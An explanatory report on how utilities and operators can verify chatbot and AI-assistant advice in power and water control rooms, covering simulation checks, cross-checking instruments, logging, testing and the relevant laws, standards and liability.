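A simulator shows what a proposed action would do, including effects nobody thought to ask about. It can be simple. Suppose the wet well in the pumping scene has a floor area of 10 square metres, the second pump removes 20 litres a second, and sewage arrives 10 litres a second faster than the first pump can remove it.

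If the second pump starts at 2.1 metres and stops at 2.0, the well holds 1,000 litres between the two levels. That volume takes 100 seconds to fill and another 100 seconds to empty, so the pump starts every 200 seconds, or 18 times an hour. At the original start level of 2.5 metres, the volume is 5,000 litres and the pump starts 3.6 times an hour.

More generally, if *V* is the volume between the two levels, *Q* the pump's flow and *q* the surplus inflow, the time between starts is

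*V*/*q* + *V*/(*Q* − *q*).

The time between starts is shortest when *q* is half of *Q*, where it equals 4*V*/*Q*. If the motor can tolerate ten starts an hour, 4*V*/*Q* must be at least 360 seconds. *V* must then be at least 1,800 litres, which means a start level of 2.18 metres or higher. The sewage had already reached 2.2 metres, so a start level of 2.2 metres would have started the pump immediately without wearing it out, which means the chatbot's idea was good and only its number was wrong.

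This model leaves out the partly blocked discharge pipe that the chatbot had also suggested. If both pumps share that pipe, the second one will move less than 20 litres a second, and the real well will behave differently from the model. Larger simulators also leave things out. Stewart and colleagues, writing about simulated data for training AI, put the combined inaccuracies at around 10%. If the same margin applied to a proposed action, a power line that reached 97% of its limit in the simulator might be overloaded in reality.

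A simulator also needs a precise instruction. It can test "open switch 14" but not "relieve the northern lines". *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) trains a model to write its proposals in a restricted format so that software can check whether they are feasible before anyone carries them out.

#### eGridGPT

*eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024), from the US energy laboratory now called the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), presents a design for a control-room assistant built around simulation. In this design, an operator asks a question while live grid data flows into the system. A language model proposes responses, and a digital twin of the grid simulates them before the operator sees them. The operator can then add a complication, such as the loss of a communication link, and the system simulates the options again. It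 discards any that would cause a major outage and shows the rest to the operator, who makes the final decision.

A filter like this can only reject bad proposals, so it doesn't help if the model never produces a good one. It also works only if the digital twin matches the real grid. If the live data wrongly shows a line in service, the model may propose sending power over it, and the proposal will pass the simulation.

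The only test in the 2024 report concerns matching grid operators' equipment data with planners'. The two groups often use different names for the same equipment, and staff can spend weeks reconciling the lists. A small language model matched them within minutes. The researchers then simulated one grid event with the matched data and with the operators' own model. The curves for power flow on one major route and frequency at one point were very close. The result is useful, but it doesn't show whether eGridGPT recommends good actions or whether its simulations screen out bad ones. The report mentions comparing eGridGPT with the exams that grid operators take, but gives no scores.

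Later material shows progress on parts of the design. Kroposki's December 2025 slides, *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, list 1,000 outage scenarios in 30 minutes (about 1.8 seconds each) as one use and present an alarm assistant called SEA-IT. They describe the fully automated link between eGridGPT and the digital twin as a "next step". Six months later, *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) showed a SEA-IT dashboard with a model running on site. NLR's web page *Super Intelligence for the Power Grid*, which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, describes agents that prepare and run planning simulations, with human experts checking the assumptions and results. The page, updated in October 2026, still refers readers to the 2024 report for eGridGPT. No trial of the complete loop with working operators appears to be public.

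### Instruments, colleagues and logs

Calculations in a simulator or spreadsheet start from an assumption about the plant's current state, which operators can check against instruments. Stewart and colleagues give the example that a sudden dip in voltage and frequency is probably a real disturbance if it appears across the whole system, but may be a bad reading if it appears at only one sensor. They also warn that a zero in SCADA data can mean a sensor is offline. A chatbot that receives only a zero flow reading may well treat it as real and explain why the flow has stopped.

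The instruments have to be able to fail independently. Two screens showing the same level sensor count as one instrument, and two sensors on the same power supply can fail together. A float switch that trips mechanically at 2.2 metres is a much better check on an electronic level sensor. Neither instrument will show whether 2.1 metres is a sensible start level, because that depends on what happens next.

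A colleague can help with such questions, especially one who knows the site. The check works better if the operator describes the problem and the readings before mentioning the chatbot's answer, so that the colleague has to work out an answer independently. Someone who hears "the chatbot suggests 2.1, does that sound right?" may overlook the same thing the operator did. Grid control rooms are well suited to this because operators there already make important decisions together, according to Choi and colleagues. At a small utility, getting a second opinion at 3 a.m. means waking the on-call engineer, which is reasonable for a decision about a reservoir gate but not for every alarm.

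Logging can help prevent repeated mistakes, though not the first one. CISA recommends recording the time, inputs and outputs of an AI system under an identity distinct from any ordinary user or machine. eGridGPT's design labels each outcome with the time and its source, either the model or the operator. When a chatbot only gives advice, its answer is difficult to connect to the operator's action, because the chatbot's log contains the advice and the SCADA log contains only the new set point. A short note from the operator, such as "start level lowered on chatbot's suggestion", would connect them.

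The log should include answers that staff rejected. Otherwise, a utility that finds three bad answers in its incident reports can't tell whether they came from thirty consultations or three thousand. The log should also record the model version, so that an engineer can see whether a run of errors began with an update. For agents, it should show what the model looked up. Without that record, nobody could have noticed that Fu and Gabriel's agent sometimes answered without searching. The log contains much the same sensitive detail as the prompts, so it needs the same protection.

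### Testing a tool before staff rely on it

These checks apply to single answers, but a utility that buys or builds an assistant can also test the tool as a whole. Under CISA's joint guidance, testing starts on equipment set aside for the purpose, where simple simulations allow quick repeats. It then moves to a more realistic setup, still separate from the plant, with real controllers connected to a simulated process. The tool should go into the working plant only after enough of this testing, and then for further tests. Stewart and colleagues add a "shadow mode", in which the AI makes recommendations for some months while staff decide without relying on them, and someone compares the recommendations with the staff's decisions.

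The guidance also favors a "push" arrangement, in which the control network sends the AI the data it needs and the AI has no standing connection back into that network. For data that has to cross to the business network, the guidance recommends one-way transfer through a holding area that staff can audit. These measures keep an intruder who takes over the AI from using it to reach the controllers, but they do not prevent an operator from acting on the AI's wrong advice.

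How much testing is enough depends on the grade of the decision. As an illustration, Stewart and colleagues suggest letting a tool act by itself in certain functions once its recommendations have proved correct 99% of the time. At that rate, a utility that consulted the tool 2,000 times a year would get 20 wrong answers, and the 99% figure doesn't show whether those would be harmless or dangerous.

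Showing that dangerous answers are rare takes many trials. To be 95% confident that fewer than one answer in 1,000 is unsafe, a utility needs about 3,000 answers in a row without an unsafe one. A model that gave one unsafe answer per 1,000 on average would still have about a 5% chance of passing that test (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At 2,000 consultations a year, the test takes eighteen months in shadow mode, and the provider may well replace the model in the meantime. Testing on simulated cases is faster, but its value depends on how well the cases are written.

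Assurance means documented evidence that a tool is safe enough for a stated use. For a control-room assistant, that evidence would include the questions it may answer, the version tested, the scenarios, the errors found, and the point at which staff must stop using it. CISA recommends setting that stopping point in advance. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) looked for such evidence in a related field, computer network and cloud operations. They found it comparatively strong for assistants that only read data or diagnose faults, and much less complete for systems that change settings. People in that field don't operate pumps or breakers, but they have had longer to work on checking changes automatically, so infrastructure operators are unlikely to be further ahead.

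### Checking a public chatbot on a phone

Most checks on single answers still work when an operator asks a public chatbot, because they don't depend on a connection to the model. The operator can open the set-point schedule, use the spreadsheet, compare instruments and ring a colleague. The operator can also test the proposed action in a simulator, if the site has one and there is time to type the action in.

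The chatbot lacks these built-in protections. It has no verification gate, so the operator sees a wrong number before anyone has checked it. The utility can't restrict the chatbot to eight types of question or reliably log the conversations, and the app may not show exactly which version of the model answered.

Stewart and colleagues consider AI in the public cloud suitable only for low-consequence uses. This is again a judgement, based on factors such as where the data is stored and how much control the utility has. The recovery-plan review similarly concludes that a model with nothing attached to it is suitable for practice exercises, notes and first drafts, but not for decisions during a live restoration.

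The operator at 3 a.m. with a rising wet well and a phone still had time to look up the stop level. On the invented figures above, the sewage would have taken five minutes to rise from 2.2 to 2.5 metres, when the second pump would have started by itself, so the operator could safely have done nothing while looking. Before acting on any chatbot's advice, it helps to ask what will happen if nobody touches anything for the next five minutes. Often the automatic controls will cope, which leaves time for a check. If they won't, there is no time to check a chatbot's answer, and the operator needs a written emergency procedure instead.

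### Asking a second language model

A quick alternative is to paste the answer into another company's chatbot and ask whether it is right. This is better than nothing, but the grid outage that four companies' models all missed suggests that it is a weak check.

Agreement between two models is weaker evidence when they share errors. Suppose that two models each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 95% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 0.25% of questions, and when they agree, the answer is right 99.7% of the time. Now suppose that the second model is also wrong on 60% of the questions the first gets wrong. Both are then wrong on 3% of questions and both right on 93%, so when they agree, the answer is right 96.9% of the time (93 ÷ 96). The second model's agreement should therefore raise an operator's confidence from 95% to only about 97%, but it probably raises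 it by much more.

Models' errors overlap partly because they were trained on much of the same text, but mainly because they receive the same question. If the operator leaves out the pump's stop level, no chatbot can take it into account. A second model is more useful when it has information the first lacked, such as the set-point schedule, or when it gets a different task. If the operator asks it to list the facts that would make 2.1 metres a bad choice, it might well mention the stop level, which the operator could then look up.

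Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement. In the example with shared errors, the two models disagree on 4% of questions. One of them must be wrong each time, which is a good reason to stop and check the manual.

Some utilities may want software that reviews every recommendation, using either a second model or fixed rules. False alarms then become a problem, and CISA advises operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 recommendations are unsafe, and the reviewer flags 18 of them along with 10% of the safe ones. Only 18 of the 116 flags, or about 16%, are correct. Staff will soon start ignoring the warnings if five out of six are mistaken.

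Stewart and colleagues recommend backing up AI with models of different designs, and suggest a simple rule-based checker to catch recommendations that break a known limit. A physical calculation or a fixed rule is a more independent check on a language model's advice than another language model is. A rule that the second pump's start level must be at least 18 centimetres above its stop level would have caught the chatbot's mistake every time, and an engineer could have written it in a few minutes.

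## Laws, standards and official guidance

Outside nuclear power, none of the main laws and standards for power and water appears to require anyone to check a chatbot's answer before acting on it, though many hold the utility responsible for what happens afterwards. The table summarizes each one.

| Instrument | Binding? | On whom? | Does it reach advice given to a person? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
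| Joint guidance, December 2025 | No | Nobody | Partly | Nobody |
| North American grid security standards | Yes | Owners and operators of the high-voltage grid | They cover what staff disclose, not the answer | Grid auditors and the federal regulator |
| North American grid operating standards | Yes | The same companies | Only through the action that follows | The same auditors |
| US water risk assessments | Yes | Drinking-water systems serving more than 3,300 people | Not expressly | Utilities certify their own |
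| New York order, September 2026 | Yes | 12 named utilities | They must describe human oversight and verification | The state commission |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Yes, from December 2027 | Suppliers and users of high-risk systems | Only if the assistant is a safety component | National authorities |
| EU network security law | Yes, through national laws | Mostly medium and large utilities | Not expressly | National authorities |
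| IEC 62443 | Only if a contract or regulator requires it | Whoever agreed to it | Not expressly | Customers and certifiers |
| NIST's AI frameworks | No | Nobody | Yes, in general terms | Nobody |

### The joint guidance of December 2025

The joint guidance from nine agencies in seven countries is the official document that comes closest to addressing advisory use. CISA and its partners state that it is voluntary and does not override existing legal obligations.

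The best-known line in the agencies' guidance is that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. The agencies mean functional safety, but it is less clear what they count as using a model to "make" a decision. The operator at the pumping station, for example, made the decision personally after reading a chatbot's suggestion. Elsewhere, the agencies suggest putting the recommendations of "more passive" AI systems through change management, which would be pointless if nobody were meant to act on them. They probably mean that a person has to make the decision but may still ask a model about it.

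In CyberScoop's opinion article *New cybersecurity guidance paves the way for AI in critical infrastructure*, Diana Kelley, an executive at the security vendor Noma Security, also reads the guidance as giving AI the role of adviser rather than controller. One sentence accidentally omits the word "not", so it reads as if the agencies recommend LLMs for safety decisions, although Kelley quotes the line correctly in the next paragraph. A utility should take its wording from the original guidance.

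The guidance barely covers a utility operator's use of a free chatbot on a phone. It applies to AI systems in operational technology (OT) environments and defines an AI-enabled OT system as one with at least one AI component. The chatbot is not a component of any system the utility owns. The agencies' advice on inventories, vendor contracts and off switches also assumes that the utility chose the AI or bought a product containing it.

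The advice in these documents that comes closest to covering public chatbots is to keep sensitive data away from outside models and to inspect prompts and outputs. The documents do not discuss whether an operator may consult a public chatbot during an alarm, which questions are acceptable, or whether the operator should tell anyone. A utility could follow every recommendation and still have no rules on these points.

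The list of contributors may partly explain the emphasis. It includes the oil company BP, unnamed Australian infrastructure organisations, and five firms that sell network or security products: Cisco, Darktrace, Fortinet, Nozomi Networks and Palo Alto Networks. It does not include any of the companies that run the leading chatbots.

### North American grid rules

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the bulk power system, roughly the high-voltage network and the larger power plants. In the US, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them, and a violation can cost a company more than a million dollars a day. The legal definition of this system, which NERC cites in comments to the US Department of Energy, excludes facilities used in local distribution. The control room that switches a town's power lines therefore falls mostly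 outside these rules. A state regulator oversees it instead, or often the town council if the town owns the utility.

#### Protected information

Two of NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) security standards, CIP-004 and CIP-011, protect information that could help someone attack a grid control system. At sites of high or medium importance, companies must decide who may see such information, withdraw access when people leave, and protect it wherever it is stored or used. A network diagram normally qualifies, but a device name without context does not. Uploading a network diagram to a chatbot therefore probably discloses protected information, while asking what an alarm means probably does not.

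Since January 2024, revised versions of both standards have made it easier to keep protected information with a cloud provider. A company can encrypt a file and hold the only key, so the provider's staff cannot read it. This doesn't work for a chatbot, because the model has to process the text in readable form. The company would therefore have to treat the provider as having access to the information, and authorise that access.

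Other revisions deal with computing in general. FERC (2026) approved 11 updated CIP standards in March so that companies can use virtualization, which runs several software-defined computers on shared hardware. NERC began a separate project on third-party cloud services in 2023.

#### What the auditors found

In October 2026, FERC released its staff's findings from the year's CIP audits. Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* reports that the auditors found AI tools increasingly embedded in "CIP-networked environments". The staff report lists ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot as examples. Companies generally had the tools under control but handled their access differently. Staff linked the subject to three requirements of CIP-004, which cover granting access, revoking it and controlling access to protected information.

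The audits provide better evidence than any survey does that commercial chatbots have come close to grid control systems, but this evidence is limited. The audits are confidential and covered only "several" companies. The published findings concern what the tools could reach and don't show whether an operator ever asked one about an alarm.

The findings also have little legal force. The staff report creates no new standard, and companies can decline the recommendations that go beyond existing standards. FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025), the previous edition, notes that such reports do not bind the Commission. Companies must still follow the underlying standards, and auditors will keep looking at this area. Ampyx Cyber's *NERC 2027 CMEP Implementation Plan* explains that NERC's monitoring plan for 2027 lists protected system information under "Security",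 one of five priorities.

Another standard, CIP-010, requires companies to record a baseline for each important control system and review changes to it. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* points out that a provider can update a model without altering anything in that baseline, so the update need not trigger a review. The article suggests treating each new model version as a change and recording the version, the date, the tests and the decision on whether to return to the old version. It also suggests a review whenever somebody alters a human approval step, because that step keeps the tool advisory. These are sensible ideas, but Ampyx Cyber is a consultancy that sells services in this field, and it acknowledges that the link between FERC's findings and change control is its own analysis.

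According to a post on Energy Central, a website for utility professionals, almost all the CIP standards predate generative AI and do not address it. The post describes a discussion among grid security specialists about how, rather than whether, to expand the standards to allow AI on systems that directly monitor or control the grid. Even expanded standards would be security rules governing what the tool can access and what staff disclose to it, so a utility could comply with all of them and still get wrong answers from the tool.

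#### Operating standards and certification

NERC's operating standards apply to what operators do. TOP-001 requires a transmission operator to act to keep its area of the grid reliable and to ensure that area's condition is assessed at least every 30 minutes. If someone takes the wrong line out of service on a chatbot's advice, the company is as responsible as if the idea had been that person's own. The next assessment should reveal an overload, but that could be half an hour later.

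To catch mishearings between people, COM-002 normally has the person who receives a spoken operating instruction repeat it back and the sender confirm that it was understood. A chatbot's suggestion is not an operating instruction, so nobody has to repeat it back or confirm it, even if it leads to the same switching.

PER-003 requires companies to staff real-time grid positions with people who hold a NERC certificate, which they earn by passing an exam and maintain through training. The certificate shows that the operator can do the job but does not limit whom or what the operator may consult.

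NERC directly addressed the use of AI for advice in a 2024 white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations, which treats these tools as support for human operators. The white paper is not binding, and NERC does not appear to have turned it into a standard.

### Water law in the United States

America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 requires every community drinking-water system that serves more than 3,300 people to assess its risks and write an emergency plan. The assessment must cover computer and automated systems, chemical handling, and operation and maintenance. The utility repeats the assessment every five years and certifies its completion to EPA, but does not submit the assessment.

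Bochman, the water consultant, argues that Congress wrote the law mainly to address unauthorised access to systems under human control. The text partly supports him, because it lists two kinds of threat, malevolent acts and natural hazards, and an honest mistake based on a wrong answer is neither. A utility could still discuss chatbots under operation and maintenance, but it is not required to. The deadlines for the second round of assessments ran from March 2025 to June 2026, so a utility that left chatbots out may not have to review its assessment until 2030 or 2031.

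The act also does not cover sewage works, including the pumping station in the scene. They come under the Clean Water Act, whose permits require proper operation and maintenance. An overflow into a river generally violates the permit, whatever caused it.

In March 2023, EPA told states to include cybersecurity in their regular inspections of drinking-water systems. Three states sued, with support from the American Water Works Association and an association of rural utilities, and EPA withdrew the instruction that October. The instruction would not have required inspectors to check the quality of advice from language models.

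The rules on water quality are stricter, and they apply to results. Under federal law, a plant that treats river or lake water may not let the chlorine in water leaving the plant stay below 0.2 mg/L for more than four hours. In the constructed example, the operator who entered 8.8 pounds a day set a dose of only 0.5 mg/L. Impurities could use up most of that chlorine, so the plant might break the law the same night.

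The opposite mistake is less likely to count as a violation. The federal maximum for chlorine is 4.0 mg/L, but it applies to a yearly average of samples from the pipes. Suppose that the samples normally show 1.5 mg/L and that one day's overdose raises the level to 7. With daily samples, the average for the year is

(364 × 1.5 + 7) ÷ 365 = 1.52 mg/L,

which is well within the limit. The bad advice has reached people's taps without breaking this rule, so the regulator may never ask where the figure came from.

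States also license water plant operators and can suspend or revoke a licence for negligence. Operators therefore have a personal reason to check a chemical dose, but the licensing rules do not cover how to check one suggested by a chatbot.

### State regulators start asking

New York has asked utilities for more information about their AI use than the federal government has. In September 2026, its Public Service Commission ordered 12 named utilities, including Con Edison and National Grid, to file an inventory of their AI systems. According to Ampyx Cyber's *New York Utility AI Inventory Order*, each utility had to file by 16 November, unless it got an extension, and state the level of human oversight for every system. A second filing, on the utility's AI policies, must describe its "verification methodologies", its testing before use, and how people can override the system.

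That second filing comes closer to addressing advisory use than anything in the federal rules, because a utility must explain how it verifies a model's output. The order sets no minimum for that verification, so a utility could presumably comply by answering "a qualified operator reviews the output." But the commission will compare each answer with the utility's existing legal duty to provide safe and reliable service, so a weak answer could have consequences even without a new AI law.

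The plan for twice-yearly reports comes from the commission's chair, but the order requires only these two filings. A department staff member called the inventory "step zero".

*New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) mentions facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service, all uses that a company would normally know about. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026) reports that the regulators see the growing use of AI to manage utilities as a new risk to critical infrastructure. Dependency can also grow through unsanctioned use, which will not appear in the inventories. But utilities could disclose whether they have a rule about such use, and the commission could ask any that don't disclose this.

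Arizona is at an earlier stage. The Arizona Corporation Commission's *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson Opens Formal Inquiry* (2026) asks electric and gas companies and the larger water companies to describe their use of AI, including in planning, storm response and purchasing. The inquiry's stated aims include greater efficiency. The commission scheduled a workshop with EPRI and four utilities for October.

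### European law

#### Is a chatbot a safety component?

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. One category covers AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Bochman's statement that the act classifies critical-infrastructure AI as high-risk is too broad, because this category covers only safety components. A model that writes a water company's board reports, for example, is not one. It is also unclear whether the category includes sewage pumping and flood barriers, since neither is obviously part of supplying water.

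The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone them for this category until 2 December 2027.

The act defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. For infrastructure, an explanatory recital narrows this to systems that directly protect the infrastructure, people or property, but that the infrastructure can function without. Its examples include systems that monitor water pressure.

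The classification also depends on the supplier's intended use for the system, as shown by its instructions and advertising. OpenAI does not sell ChatGPT as a protective device for waterworks, so an operator's use of it to answer a question almost certainly falls outside the high-risk category. An assistant sold to waterworks to warn of dangerous pressure might well be high-risk, even if it only gives advice. A utility that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose becomes the system's provider under the act, with duties that include risk management, technical documentation and human oversight.

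Some listed systems can be exempt from the high-risk rules, for example if they only do preparatory work and do not materially influence a decision. Summarising old maintenance records would probably qualify for this exemption, but recommending a chlorine dose probably would not.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system gives recommendations for human decisions. Few other provisions of binding law mention automation bias. The article does not apply to public chatbots, and the act's separate duties for general-purpose models fall on the developer.

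From February 2025, the original act also required organisations that use AI at work, including ordinary chatbots, to give their staff enough "AI literacy". The European Commission later proposed dropping this requirement and having governments encourage AI literacy instead, in the same package that delayed the high-risk rules.

#### Network security law

The EU's NIS2 directive sets security rules for energy, drinking water, waste water and other sectors, mostly for companies with at least 50 employees or more than €10 million in turnover. Member states had to write it into national law by October 2024, but many were late. Companies must train staff and manage risks to their networks and information systems, including risks from suppliers. Managers must approve and oversee these measures and can be liable for failures. Fines for the most important companies can reach at least €10 million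 or 2% of worldwide turnover.

NIS2 clearly covers the risk created when an engineer uploads a control diagram to a public chatbot. It is less clear that it covers a wrong answer from the chatbot. The directive defines an incident as something that compromises data, or services that depend on information systems. If an engineer enters a wrong set point from the chatbot and a pump stops, a lawyer could argue that the service was compromised, or that the information system did what an authorised person told it to do. The second argument seems stronger because the command came from an authorised person, which is also why OT security lets it through.

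### Technical standards and NIST's frameworks

IEC 62443 becomes binding when a contract or a regulator requires it. A utility might require its control-system supplier to meet the standard and ask for a certificate from a body such as ISASecure. The certificate would cover the supplier's products or working methods, but not a separate commercial chatbot that the utility's staff use.

CISA and its partners note that international AI standards are broadly written for IT. The agencies refer utilities to three documents on securing AI models and their data from the European standards body ETSI. A utility could use these to question a provider about security, but not to judge whether an operating setting, such as a start level of 2.1 metres, is a good one. Contributors from NERC, Idaho National Laboratory and the equipment makers Rockwell and Schneider worked on an AI study from the ISA Global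 Cybersecurity Alliance, an industry group, so people who influence control-system standards are at least working on the subject.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is voluntary and applies to any organisation. Its 2024 supplement on generative AI was not written for control rooms, but it is more relevant to advisory use than most binding rules because it discusses false output and excessive reliance on AI. In April 2026, NIST published a concept note for a version of the framework specific to critical infrastructure. A finished version would still be voluntary, but regulators and courts sometimes treat voluntary frameworks as a sign of what a careful company does.

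### Rules for AI developers

Recent federal action concerns the companies that build models. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Reuters named them in December as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The commitments place no duty on utilities or other users of the models.

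The three main AI bills before Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) in the AI newsletter Transformer. None is law. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That might help someone harmed by an agent that opened a valve itself, but a chatbot that only recommended opening the valve has arguably taken no action, so even this proposal might not cover advisory use.

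### Who is liable

In most legal systems, an employer is liable for an employee's negligence at work, often even if the employee broke an internal rule such as a ban on chatbots. If a water plant operator negligently sets the wrong chlorine dose and people who fall ill sue, the operator is more likely to lose a job or licence than to pay damages.

The utility's liability would depend mainly on whether it took reasonable care. The joint guidance is voluntary, but a claimant's lawyer could ask why the utility ignored it, and a utility that followed it could cite it in defence. The agencies recommend defining roles in advance to avoid confusion over liability after an incident. A record of the prompt, the answer and the check would be evidence of whether the utility had been careful.

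Bochman is roughly right that the utility, rather than the AI provider, bears all the risk, but some of the loss may fall on the public. Electricity tariffs often exclude compensation for power cuts unless the company was grossly negligent, and publicly owned utilities may have partial immunity from lawsuits. Insurance coverage could also shrink. Verisk, which drafts standard insurance wording in the US, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Ordinary negligence law applies, although courts have had little practice using it in cases like this, so Bochman's broader claim that no framework exists to assign liability is too strong.

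The provider's contract protects it from most claims by the utility. Under OpenAI's consumer terms in 2025, users were to evaluate answers for accuracy and not rely on them as the sole source of truth. The terms capped the company's liability at the greater of $100 or the user's fees for the previous year. The cap would be $240 for someone paying $20 a month, while one of Bochman's invented scenarios ends in $100 million of flood damage. Large customers can negotiate better terms, but an operator with a free account can't.

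People who fall ill have no contract with the provider and can try to sue it directly. The outcome then depends largely on whether a chatbot's answer counts as a product or as information, since strict liability for defects generally applies only to products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a US appeals court found a publisher not liable to two readers who became severely ill after relying on its mushroom encyclopedia. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. A chatbot that calculates a chlorine dose resembles both the encyclopedia and the charts. In 2025, a federal court in Florida let a product-liability case against the company Character.AI proceed to the extent that it concerned the app's design rather than the ideas the app expressed.

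European law makes a similar distinction between products and information. An Austrian newspaper advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader was injured. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The EU's new product liability directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly covers software and AI, but its recitals still exclude mere information. It also compensates only individuals, so a utility could not use it to recover the cost of a worn-out pump. The EU dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

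Even if a court treats a model's answer as a product, the provider can point out that a trained operator read it, was able to check it and chose to act on it. Human review is meant to protect the public, but it can also help the provider defend itself against liability claims.

### Is there a governance gap?

Bochman says water utilities are in a "governance vacuum". Vendors offer them AI for maintenance, SCADA and preserving the knowledge of retired staff, but the frameworks that govern the utilities do not address what happens when an authorised tool gives bad advice. The CIP standards do not address this either, and there are few AI standards for OT. Bochman has an interest as a consultant, since the last paper in his series proposes a remedy based on an engineering method he helped to develop.

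The opposing view is that existing law already covers all of this. A utility must deliver safe water and reliable power, and its legal duty is the same whether a bad decision came from a chatbot, a manual or a tired engineer. CISA and its partners write, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety." New York's commission is relying on a duty that existed long before language models. Regulators have also managed without a general rule requiring operators to double-check spreadsheets. This view also benefits interested parties, since it spares utilities new paperwork and leaves AI companies with few duties towards the plants that use their products.

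The second view is right about responsibility, because an operator who follows a chatbot still has all the same duties, and a new law to establish that would add little. But holding operators responsible afterwards is a weak protection against events that are rare, severe or hard to see. The day of heavy chlorine did not push the yearly average over the limit. An overload that interlocks stop in time may leave no violation to investigate. A small town's utility may also be unable to pay for the harm from one bad reservoir release, so the threat of a lawsuit cannot make it as careful as the risk warrants.

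The rules therefore leave a gap, though a narrower one than Bochman describes. Hardly anyone has to show in advance how staff check the advice they act on, even though someone is nearly always answerable for the action itself. A rule that named chatbots might become outdated quickly and would not cover other sources of bad advice, such as a spreadsheet with the wrong unit.

US quality-assurance rules for nuclear plants, which date from 1970, require the owner to have safety-related designs verified by people other than those who produced them. The verifier can use a design review, another method of calculation or a test. The rules cover design work rather than decisions made on shift, and applying them to every pump setting would be impractical. However, a water or power regulator could require the same verification for permanent set points, interlock limits and emergency procedures, whether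 an engineer, a consultant or a language model produced them.
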